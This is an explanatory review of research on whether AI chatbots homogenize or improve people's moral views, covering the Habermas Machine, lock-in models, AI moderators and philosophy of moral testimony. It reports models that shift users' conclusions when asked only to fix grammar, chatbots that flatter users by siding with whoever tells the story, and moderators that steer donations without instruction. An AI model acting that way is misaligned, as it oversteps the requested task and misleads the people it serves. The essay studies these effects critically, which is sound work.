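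The students had made small changes in various directions, while the models made large changes towards support for self-driving cars, often even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that America was not ready for these cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, so the sentence no longer made sense.

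Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of those relied on it heavily. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 69% higher among these heavy users than among people without access. People who had access but used the model lightly or not at all wrote essays similar to those of people without access. The heavy users' essays are weaker evidence than the edited essays, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model but not how much people used it. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay.

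The heavy users said that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the results as the control group. They evidently noticed that the text did not sound like them, so more uniform writing does not have to mean more uniform convictions. If a million people let a model soften their comments on same-sex marriage, the comments would become more alike, but the writers might vote as before.

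Text can still influence belief. Some writers adopt the views they have helped to write, as participants in the autocomplete experiments did. Readers may misjudge what other people think. If every objection to same-sex marriage is softened online, opposition will seem rarer than it is, and some opponents may stay silent or reconsider. Shahid and colleagues did not test whether rewritten comments have either effect.

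### Does it reach what people believe?

Two experiments directly measured how much people's views varied. Rahman and colleagues found a mild narrowing in how sharply people ranked their values, and DeliberationBench compared the influence of chatbots with that of deliberative polls. Experiments this short cannot detect a convergence that takes years.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way people's views could converge. Models learn from what people say, and people learn from the models, but neither adjusts for the fact that some of what it learns originally came from itself. The paper calls the possible result lock-in: one set of beliefs becomes dominant and stays dominant, even if it is false or harmful.

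Their mathematical model describes a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps collecting evidence, which is imprecise but would eventually lead to the right answer. Everyone also consults the same AI adviser, which forms its estimate by combining theirs. Suppose Ann's first estimate happens to be too high. This slightly raises the adviser's estimate, which she treats as independent confirmation of her own. She becomes more confident, the adviser's next estimate reflects her greater confidence, and the same evidence is counted again.

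The outcome depends on whether this echo fades or grows. Let λ₁ be the weight the adviser gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the adviser's, where 1 means as much as one's own. With N − 1 people, one unit of the adviser's confidence adds λ₂ to each person's confidence, and each of them passes back λ₁ of that. The total that returns to the adviser is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

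If this number is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and new evidence gradually leads the group to the right answer. If it is more than 1, the echo grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. The group then becomes certain of whatever it happened to believe early on, and later evidence hardly changes its view.

For 100 people, the product reaches the threshold when both weights are 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition. But it assumes the adviser gives each person the same weight no matter how many people there are. If the adviser divided a total weight of 1 equally among its users, each would get 1/(N − 1), and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the adviser more than themselves. The researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group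 grows.

The theorem is also less alarming than the phrase "false belief" suggests. It shows that above the threshold the group will never settle on exactly the right number, but the group could still settle on one that is nearly correct, because the early errors of 100 people partly cancel out. The model also assumes that people never share their beliefs with each other, that nobody realizes the adviser has been learning from them, and that there is a right answer, which philosophers dispute in the case of morality.

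The researchers then simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulations covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, opinions converged near one extreme. But the simulated people were all copies of the same model, were told how far to trust the authority, and received no outside evidence, so real people's opinions may converge less easily.

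For evidence from real users, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site offering free access to OpenAI's models. They extracted the concepts from users' messages and focused on those about morality, politics or religion. To measure diversity, they arranged all the concepts in a tree, drew pairs at random and measured the smallest branch containing both. Larger branches indicate more diverse messages.

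Over the year, the diversity of these value-related concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined the dates when the site switched to a newer model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. When they tracked the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after the switches, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

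Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people ask about because it refuses different requests or is better at particular tasks. More importantly, the study measured what people wrote about, not what they believed. A user arguing for abortion and one arguing against it would look alike by this measure if they mentioned the same concepts.

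### How quickly could a common pull narrow people's views?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) links the worry about uniform thinking to repeated exposure to similar outputs. A simple model illustrates why repetition matters, though it does not estimate what chatbots do.

Suppose that each conversation moves a person a fraction w of the way towards one common view, c. Someone whose view is x then moves to

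new view = (1 − w) × x + w × c

The average view moves by the same rule, so each person's distance from the average is multiplied by 1 − w. The variance is therefore multiplied by the square of that:

new variance = (1 − w)² × old variance

In Case D of the five-person example, c was 7 and w was 0.5, which cut the variance from 4 to 1. If w is only 0.1, one conversation leaves 81% of the variance, and a small experiment could easily miss that change. Ten such conversations leave about 12% (0.81^10).

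A chatbot that adapts to its users pulls them together less. Suppose its answer is a weighted average of the user's own view, with weight s, and the common view, with weight 1 − s. A user who moves a fraction w of the way towards this answer moves a fraction w(1 − s) of the way towards the common view. If the chatbot exaggerates the user's lean, s is greater than 1, so users move away from the common view and the variance grows. The table shows the results for w = 0.1.

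| What the chatbot does | s | Pull towards the common view | Variance left after ten conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same answer | 0 | 0.1 | 12% |
| Goes halfway to meet the user | 0.5 | 0.05 | 36% |
| Mostly mirrors the user | 0.9 | 0.01 | 82% |
| Mirrors the user completely | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Exaggerates the user's lean | 1.5 | −0.05 | 265% |

So a shared outlook may have little effect if the models rarely express it to people who disagree. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, GPT-5.5's own choice was £97, but its average suggestion was £36.70. If the people it advised were planning to give about £30, as the people without advice did, then s was about 0.9. This is a rough estimate from one decision, and s may differ on other topics. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes slightly more extreme,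 which corresponds to an s above 1.

The table's figures also hold only if the effect of each conversation lasts. If it wears off completely before the next one, the variance after the tenth conversation is 81%, the same as after the first. If people regain half of their lost distance from the average between conversations, the variance just after each conversation levels off at about 67%. The value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured recovered by the next dilemma, but some effects of persuasion lasted for weeks, so how quickly people recover may matter as much as how strongly each conversation pulls them toward the average.

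People may also converge on more than one view. Suppose half the population uses a chatbot that pulls towards 3 and the other half uses one that pulls towards 7. Eventually all users of the same chatbot agree, but the variance of the whole population is 4, the same as among the original five people. A researcher who looked only at the overall spread would not notice that people had split into two camps.

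### Towards the middle, or towards the experts?

Commentators including the journalist John Burn-Murdoch and the philosopher Dan Williams see the common pull more favorably, as one towards moderate or expert opinion. The idea has some appeal because social media platforms profit from posts that provoke people, while an AI company sells the same product to people of all political views and may lose customers if its answers are often wrong or offensive.

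Some of the evidence fits this view. People who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays about money, and ChatGPT persuaded some people with mistaken beliefs about economics to accept what most economists think. Other evidence shows a shift to one side instead. The edited essays about self-driving cars moved towards support, and GPT-4 softened comments by opponents of same-sex marriage but left supporters' positions unchanged.

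What counts as moderate also depends on the country. Among the Americans who wrote comments for Shahid and colleagues, 73% supported same-sex marriage and 10% opposed it. Among the Indians, 27% supported it and 44% opposed it. The same rewriting therefore moved American comments towards their group's majority opinion and Indian comments away from their group's most common one.

Moderate opinion and expert opinion can also differ. If most people are wrong about a fact and experts are right, a chatbot has to move people away from the middle to bring them closer to the experts. On many moral questions, experts disagree. The 277 philosophers Shi and Haupt studied gave more varied answers than any of the models that imitated them. A chatbot that answers a question about assisted dying in a calm, balanced tone may seem to be reporting an expert consensus when it is giving only one of the positions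 experts defend.

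## Does AI help groups deliberate about contested questions?

AI can help a group write a statement that most of its members endorse, and it can prompt people to give more reasons in a discussion. It is much less clear whether this improves their moral views. Agreement within a small group also does not necessarily make the moral views of people in general more alike.

### How the Habermas Machine works

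The best-known system for helping groups deliberate is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

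The members of a group never talk to one another. Each deals privately with the machine, as the parties to a dispute sometimes do with a human mediator. For a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the process takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member spends five minutes writing down an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system treats these predictions as ballots in a simulated election.
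3. The members rank the statements that did best, and the top one becomes the group's first statement.
4. Each member privately writes a critique of it. The models then produce revised statements in the same way, using the critiques as well as the original opinions.
5. The members rank the revised statements and choose between the winner and the first statement.

The simulated election can favor a compromise that few people would put first. Suppose a group of five ranks statements that propose lowering the voting age for all elections, lowering it for local elections only, or leaving it at 18. Two members rank them in that order and two in the reverse order. The fifth puts the local option first and lowering the age for all elections second. Under a rule that compares statements in pairs, the local option wins each comparison three to two, although only one member ranks it first. If the fifth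 member had put lowering the age for all elections first, that statement would have won.

### Do the members come to agree?

The researchers also compared the machine with human mediators. They formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member in each to mediate. These mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but were not professionals. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not significantly fairer as summaries or better at including the minority's view.

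The critiques also helped. About two-thirds of members preferred the revised statement to the first. In a separate experiment with 245 people, groups ranked revised statements higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it had not, so people did not simply prefer the latest statement.

Because people can endorse a statement without changing their minds, the researchers also asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. They scored a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages on the two sides, so a group of five that splits 4–1 scores 80 − 20 = 60 and one that splits 3–2 scores 20. On average, agreement rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one person doing so in every five discussions.

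Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. This suggests that the statement had an effect beyond exposure to other views. The comparison doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation, because these people could not reply to one another. The effect may also not depend on AI, since an exploratory analysis found that views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

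The agreement score also can't distinguish homogenization from a simple shift. Suppose five people rate a proposal 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, and then everyone moves up two points, to 5, 5, 7, 7 and 7. Agreement rises from 20 to 100, although the five differ as much as before. Some of the increase may have come from such a shift, since ratings moved towards the majority's side overall. But there were also signs of real convergence. The more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected the other members' initial views.

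Participants' own reports suggest a smaller change. In 60% of rounds they said their view had not changed, and in 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the group's final statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people must have said both that their view had not changed and that the group's statement expressed it better. In those rounds, the machine may only have worded their existing view better than they had.

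### Minority views and the virtual citizens' assembly

A system built to win endorsement could favor the majority's opinions. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that converts text into numbers and placed each opinion and group statement on a line running from one side of the question to the other. On average, 29% of members were in the minority, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority's opinions were at 1 on the line and the minority's at −1, this change would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, slightly closer to the minority.

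The machine gave minorities slightly more than their share of the text, but they still tended to lose supporters. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. This may be good or bad, depending on which side had the better case, which the researchers did not try to judge.

They also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week for three weeks. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for encouraging national pride (42% to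 57%), raising the minimum wage (77% to 85%) and reaching net zero emissions (75% to 80%). Views on Brexit did not change.

The groups' views may have shifted because people who think a question through tend to notice the same considerations, or because the machine's statements favoured certain positions and influenced them. The researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many of its members adopted it, and they concluded that AI bias had not caused the shifts. That conclusion is too firm, because the estimated link was in the direction that bias would produce, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. The study also had no comparison group that discussed the same questions without the machine. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, the participants heard no expert evidence.

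### Is endorsing a statement the same as deliberating?

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who sit alone approving a machine's sentences are not deliberating, because deliberation requires dealing with each other. In his view, the machine removes friction through which people often learn what their opponents care about. They may then agree on compromise wording without changing the underlying conflict.

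Sætra's best point is that the researchers measured endorsement and agreement, but not whether people came to respect or understand those who disagreed with them. These outcomes can change independently. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person then rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express and argue for their views. Nobody's position on policy changed, so measuring only agreement would have missed these effects.

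Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández examines the idea of democracy built into the machine, including its technical choices, such as how it combines rankings. In the voting-age example, if three members most want to lower the age for all elections, a rule that compares statements in pairs picks that statement. A rule that protects the least satisfied member instead picks the local option, which is nobody's last choice.

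In a letter to the journal Science, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the machine because it seemed objective, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They add that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Participants did know that an algorithm wrote the group statements. But an AI label doesn't always make people trust or like a text more, and it made answers to the advice-column dilemmas slightly less popular. Researchers could find out whether the label increased trust here by showing different groups the same statement, labeled as written by a machine or by a person.

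The machine's designers accept some of this criticism. In the original paper they acknowledged that people who never meet miss a chance to build relationships, and that the machine cannot check facts and should be only one part of a larger process. They also argued that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without coming to share a single view. Since then they have suggested that the machine could list what a group disagrees about, as an agenda for further discussion. They add that participants often reported learning about other viewpoints and almost never felt pressured to adopt one.

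This is a good reason to use the machine as a drafting tool, particularly for groups too large for a human mediator. It is weaker evidence that the machine improves people's views, because people can say they learned about the other side without understanding it any better.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people who use the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save a lot of time. But if deliberation improves moral views because people have to face each other's reasons, those who send a representative would miss the benefit.

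### When AI moderates a live discussion

Other researchers have added AI moderators to conversations between people. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities for causes such as disaster relief and animal welfare. In each round, members privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it for five minutes in a group chat, and then split it again. The first study compared three AI models as moderators. The second tested two styles of moderating against having no moderator.

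The moderators did not significantly increase agreement, but median agreement after the first discussion was already 91 on a 100-point scale, which left little room for an increase. Groups that agreed more also had more say over the real donations, so everyone had a reason to compromise, with or without a moderator.

The moderators did shift where the money went, but without homogenizing the groups' choices. In the second study, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less when the moderator mainly summarized the discussion, and 5.5 points less when it watched for common problems such as premature agreement. Nobody had told the moderators to favor or oppose any charity. Based on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the moderators made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them in summaries.

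Participants nevertheless preferred having a moderator, and many said that it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. That may be too harsh, since a quiet person whose one remark appears in the summary has been included in a way that counting messages would miss. Still, the moderator steered participants even though they were satisfied with it.

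AI moderators can also help groups find the right answer, at least when there is one. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each member knew some facts about the candidates that the others did not, and each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew.

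In some groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that this would help. It summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members or argued for a neglected candidate, but it had not been told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

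Part of this gain may have come from agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if its choice was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. However, groups whose AI wrote to everyone also revealed more private facts about the best candidate (an average of 2.3, compared with 1.7 without AI). When the AI wrote to members privately, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

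Some moral questions resemble this task. In the case of the colleague who calls in sick when he is well, one coworker may know about the ill child and another that he has no leave left. A moderator that draws out both facts would help the group judge him fairly. But the coworkers would still have to decide how much those facts excuse, whereas Córdova and colleagues told participants to choose the candidate with the most exceptional ratings. The researchers say it is still unclear whether such moderators help when there is no correct answer.

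### Better reasons, mostly the same verdicts

In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) studied a question without an agreed answer. They asked 217 university students what a self-driving car should do when it can save ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. The car could swerve, stay on course or choose at random. The students discussed this for ten minutes in groups of three. In two-thirds of the groups, one member was secretly GPT-5, playing either a supportive teammate who sought consensus or a contrarian who questioned people's ideas. Only about a quarter of the students in these groups realized that a teammate was an AI.

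About a fifth of the students changed their decision. The estimated rates were 30% with the contrarian AI, 21% with the supportive AI and 17% in all-human groups, but these differences were not statistically significant. Students' first choice better predicted whether they changed it. Those who had wanted the car to swerve rarely changed their minds, while those who had wanted it to choose at random often did.

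The supportive AI did affect how students argued. Students in groups with it gave a reason or a qualification for 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in all-human groups and 77% in groups with the contrarian AI. The effect seems to have been mostly limited to the conversation. When students explained their decisions alone afterwards, those who had talked with either AI did not give significantly more complex justifications than those who had not.

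The discussions with AI also moved less between moral themes. Jin and colleagues interpret this as better focus, but these groups may instead have explored fewer considerations. The AI replaced one of the three people in the group, and two people may bring up fewer themes than three.

AI can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before they discussed a policy in groups of three. Some talked with a neutral chatbot that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs were assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The policies included police use of live facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid,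 the US health program for people on low incomes.

Groups that talked with the chatbot had better discussions than those that watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and those that reflected in writing (*d* = 0.27). The improvement came from groups that contained both supporters and opponents of the policy. People who used the chatbot also reported more empathy for the other side and a better understanding of its reasons, two of the outcomes that Sætra found missing from the research on the Habermas Machine.

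The comparison with written reflection makes this stronger evidence than most, because it shows that the benefit did not come only from having time to think. The measure of quality is less reliable, because the AI model that guided the reflection also scored the discussions on criteria such as justification and respect for counterarguments. People who had picked up its way of talking may have scored higher for that reason, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and, for a sample of 108 messages, against human judgement. The index also gives credit for trying to build consensus, so the scores partly depend on the assumption that seeking agreement is good.

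The chatbot also affected when people changed their minds. Li and colleagues found that its users changed their opinions after the reflection, before meeting the group, while the others did so after the discussion. Even a chatbot that only asks questions can therefore replace some of the influence that other people would have had.

### Agreement in a group and agreement in a society

If AI helps many small groups agree, society as a whole may still become more divided. Suppose two groups of three people rate a policy from 1 to 7. The first group's ratings are 2, 2 and 5, and the second's are 3, 6 and 6. If each dissenter adopts the majority's rating, both groups become unanimous, at 2 and 6, but the variance across all six people rises from 3 to 4. This could happen in practice, because participants in the Habermas Machine experiments tended to move towards their own group's majority. In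 the virtual assembly, however, separate groups moved the same way on prisons and asylum, which gives some reason to expect the opposite on certain questions. To find out whether AI-assisted discussion homogenizes moral views, researchers would have to report the spread across all participants as well as agreement within each group.

They would also have to track how each person's views change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that participants in deliberation events, much like the five people in Case C, changed places relative to one another instead of all shifting together.

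Participants' satisfaction is weak evidence of improvement, because people were happy with moderators that steered their donations. Correct answers are better evidence, but only the hiring task had any. On moral questions, the most relevant outcomes so far are the quality of people's reasons and how well they understand their opponents. Better reasons in a discussion improve how people reach their views, but they improve the views themselves only if people are influenced by them. Some evidence suggests they are. In the events that *Beyond Polarization* examined, support for a position was more strongly linked to opinion change when it came with a good justification. But while the students who discussed the self-driving car gave more reasons when they had a supportive AI teammate, most of them kept the decision they started with.

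## What would count as moral improvement?

Whether the students who discussed the self-driving car improved depends on the standard. A content standard specifies which moral views are better, and people improve by coming to hold them. A process standard specifies better ways of reaching a view, so people can improve without changing their minds. Students who gave more reasons may have improved slightly by a process standard. A content standard is hard to apply here because people disagree about what the car should do.

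### Judging the views themselves

The best case for content standards comes from history. Almost everyone now regards the rejection of slavery as an improvement, without needing to know how carefully each abolitionist reasoned. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell pay most attention to inclusion, in which people come to recognize the moral standing of those they used to disregard, such as other races or animals. But they also count it as progress when people realize that something they accepted is wrong, or that something they condemned, such as sex before marriage, is not. So neither harsher nor milder judgements are better in general.

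Content standards are also convenient for experimenters. Crabtree and colleagues, for example, could measure how warmly people felt towards transgender people and count greater warmth as reduced prejudice.

The main weakness of judging moral improvement by whether people reach the right answer is that they have to agree on that answer beforehand. They agree about slavery, where few people need a chatbot's help, but not about assisted dying, where help would be more useful. A consensus can also be wrong, as it was in many societies that kept slaves. Defining improvement as wider moral concern doesn't settle most disputes either. Many opponents of abortion think they are extending concern to the fetus, while many supporters think they are taking women's interests more seriously than earlier generations did.

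### Judging how people reached them

Process standards measure moral improvement by whether people had accurate information, treated similar cases alike, understood the reasons on the other side, and would still endorse their view after reflection. Their great advantage is that people who disagree about assisted dying can still agree on what a good discussion of it would involve. They also allow a minority to be right.

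In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher treats progress as solving problems rather than approaching a known goal. Medicine can advance by curing diseases even if no one knows what perfect health would be. When people complain about a practice, Kitcher thinks society should examine the complaint in a discussion that includes everyone affected, uses the best available information, and requires participants to take each other's perspectives seriously. A private conversation with a chatbot leaves out most of the people affected. The chatbot could describe their point of view, but the sycophantic replies that Cheng and colleagues studied often didn't.

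In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method that one person can use alone. The person starts with the moral judgements they are most confident in, made calmly and without a personal stake, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises whichever seems less convincing, and continues until the principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

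Suppose Ann believes that lying is always wrong, but also that she should lie to a violent man who asks where his wife is hiding. She could add an exception to her principle, abandon it, or decide that she should tell him the truth. If she only makes her existing beliefs fit together, she reaches a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, she also has to consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

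People can follow this method and still end up with terrible views. Someone who starts out certain that foreigners matter less can find principles that fit that belief. Considering rival arguments makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Philosophers could require people to start from the belief that everyone matters equally, but they would then be judging views partly by their content, not only by how people reached them.

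Endorsement on reflection is also a weak test of moral improvement in persuasion experiments, because persuaded people usually endorse their new view. In the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, most participants thought they would have given the same answer without ChatGPT's advice. A better test would be whether people still endorse a view after learning how the chatbot influenced them and hearing the best arguments against it.

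### More consistent, but no better at judging

Consistency is the easiest process standard to measure, because researchers don't need to know the right answer. But there is usually more than one way to become consistent. Suppose Ben excuses a friend for calling in sick when well, but condemns a stranger who does the same. Excusing both would make him just as consistent as condemning both.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that an AI model can become more consistent without judging better. The three Google DeepMind researchers had hoped that rewarding a model for good arguments would also improve its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that, in each dilemma, no action could fulfil both conflicting duties.

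A small version of Google's Gemma 4 model then wrote sets of eight answers to each dilemma, arguing from an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It compared the answers in pairs, and the training rewarded those it judged better argued. In a separate test on arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters in about 79% of the pairs where it had a clear preference.

The researchers tested the model before and after training on dilemmas, advice posts and fables that were not part of the training.

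| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect, hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever person tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became steadier and more direct, but it was still just as likely to take the narrator's side. This is the most revealing result, because a model that sides with whoever is telling the story has not judged the quarrel on its merits. The fables are weaker evidence, since choosing the right moral also tests the ability to interpret allegory. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may simply adopt the user's premises. They trained only one small model, so larger ones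 may behave differently.

The same thing could happen to people. Someone who practises arguing with a chatbot might become more decisive and better at defending their views while still accepting a one-sided account of the facts.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar sets a more demanding test. Lazar asks whether a model's judgements about different cases make sense together, as well as whether it gives the same answer twice. A coherent set of judgements can still be objectionable, so Lazar also requires each answer to be well reasoned and within a range that society can accept. That last requirement restricts the content of answers only loosely, so it can exclude cruelty without settling the debate over assisted dying.

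### Does improvement require moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, moral beliefs can improve in the same way as beliefs about geography, by becoming more accurate. Good information and careful reasoning matter because they make accuracy more likely. A realist can also say that a whole society has become morally worse without noticing. But showing which moral views are true is difficult when thoughtful people disagree.

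Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral truths, but they can still call a change in moral views an improvement if it helps people live up to values they already hold, solves a problem in how they live together, or produces views they would keep after reflection. Some anti-realists think that calling a change an improvement simply expresses approval of it.

Realists and anti-realists can often agree that a particular change is an improvement. When Nadia learned how much money free buses would take from home care for the elderly, she became better able to act on her own values. A realist can welcome this because Nadia now understands the stakes more accurately, and an anti-realist can welcome it because her decision fits her values better.

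Realists and anti-realists disagree more when the values themselves change. Suppose a chatbot persuades Nadia to give home care twice as much weight. The change is good by her new values, but it may have gone too far by her old ones. A realist can say one of these weightings is closer to the truth, but has to explain how we could know. An anti-realist has to say whose standards should decide, and why.

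### Why a correct answer may not be enough

If some moral answers are better than others, a reliable chatbot could just tell people the better ones, but many philosophers think something would still be missing. They find it odd to rely on pure moral testimony, which is a verdict given without reasons, such as a friend's claim that eating meat is wrong. The bare recommendations in the trolley and laptop experiments were examples of such testimony.

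Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the oddness by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. People can know that an act is wrong because a reliable person told them, but to understand why it is wrong, they have to grasp the reasons. Hills describes this grasp as a set of six abilities. Take the claim that the man who called in sick deserves leniency because he has an ill child and no leave left. Someone who understands why can

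- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that he deserves leniency when told about the child and the leave;
- identify those facts as the reason when told only that he deserves leniency;
- reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a colleague whose father is dying;
- give the right reason in that similar case.

People who have only memorized the verdict may be unable to do any of this. They will struggle with new cases, and Hills thinks that even their right actions will lack some moral worth. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because honesty is good for business. Hills adds one who means well but gives the correct change only because someone said it was right, and so isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

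Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) replies that people rely on others' moral judgement all the time, often with good reason. In one of her examples, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for their wedding. They ask a friend because their own interest in the money might bias them. Other people may also have had more practice at noticing unfairness, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays.

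Sliwa thinks the most disturbing examples mislead us. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. His need to ask is disturbing, not his trust in the answer.

The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes the simpler objection that accepting a reliable answer isn't necessarily bad, even if understanding is better than knowledge alone. A person who lacks understanding may still be better off with the right answer than with the wrong one, and can look for the reasons later.

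Hills accepts much of this. She says relying on moral testimony is usually less than ideal, but not always unacceptable, and that some people would do better to follow advice than to trust their own judgement. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what people should aim for when they can work out the answer themselves.

Some philosophers also argue that the oddness of moral testimony counts against moral realism. If there were moral facts to discover, they say, relying on a moral expert should seem no stranger than relying on a geographer. Sliwa denies that moral testimony is generally odd, and argues that the more plausible anti-realist theories couldn't easily explain such oddness either.

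Her defense of testimony applies less well to chatbots. The couple chose a friend whom they had reason to trust and who had no stake in the wedding. A chatbot has no stake in it either, but it may be biased towards whoever is asking. People also often follow advice regardless of its source, so we can't assume they rely on chatbots only when they have good reason to.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can provide understanding when the speaker and listener cooperate, rather than the listener merely deferring. A chatbot that answers objections and asks the user to explain a point back might therefore improve the user's understanding in a way that a short recommendation cannot.

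However, *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account neglects the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has missed work to care for a sick child may understand the colleague's situation better than someone who can explain it fluently. A chatbot can only describe that experience to the user.

### How to design an AI moral adviser

Philosophers were debating how to design AI moral advisers before ChatGPT existed. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, divide the proposals into three types. One type, the exhaustive adviser, makes the decisions and people obey. Lara and Deckers object that people disagree about which ethical theory to program into it, and that moral progress needs dissent. If people in the nineteenth century had handed their moral decisions to such a machine, it might have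 preserved that century's views on slavery and women.

An auxiliary adviser is a machine that works out what its users' stated values imply. For example, Catholics who were unsure how their principles applied could consult an adviser designed by Catholic experts. Users are free to reject the advice, but Lara and Deckers worry that users would learn little about moral reasoning and have no reason to question their values.

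Their own proposal is a Socratic assistant, which mainly asks questions. The user suggests an answer, and the assistant checks the facts, asks what vague terms mean and points out faulty reasoning. It could also explain the main ethical theories, or warn users when they may be too tired or hungry to think well. The user always makes the final decision. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that a carefully designed assistant could be better at teaching people to make moral decisions than a human instructor using the same method.

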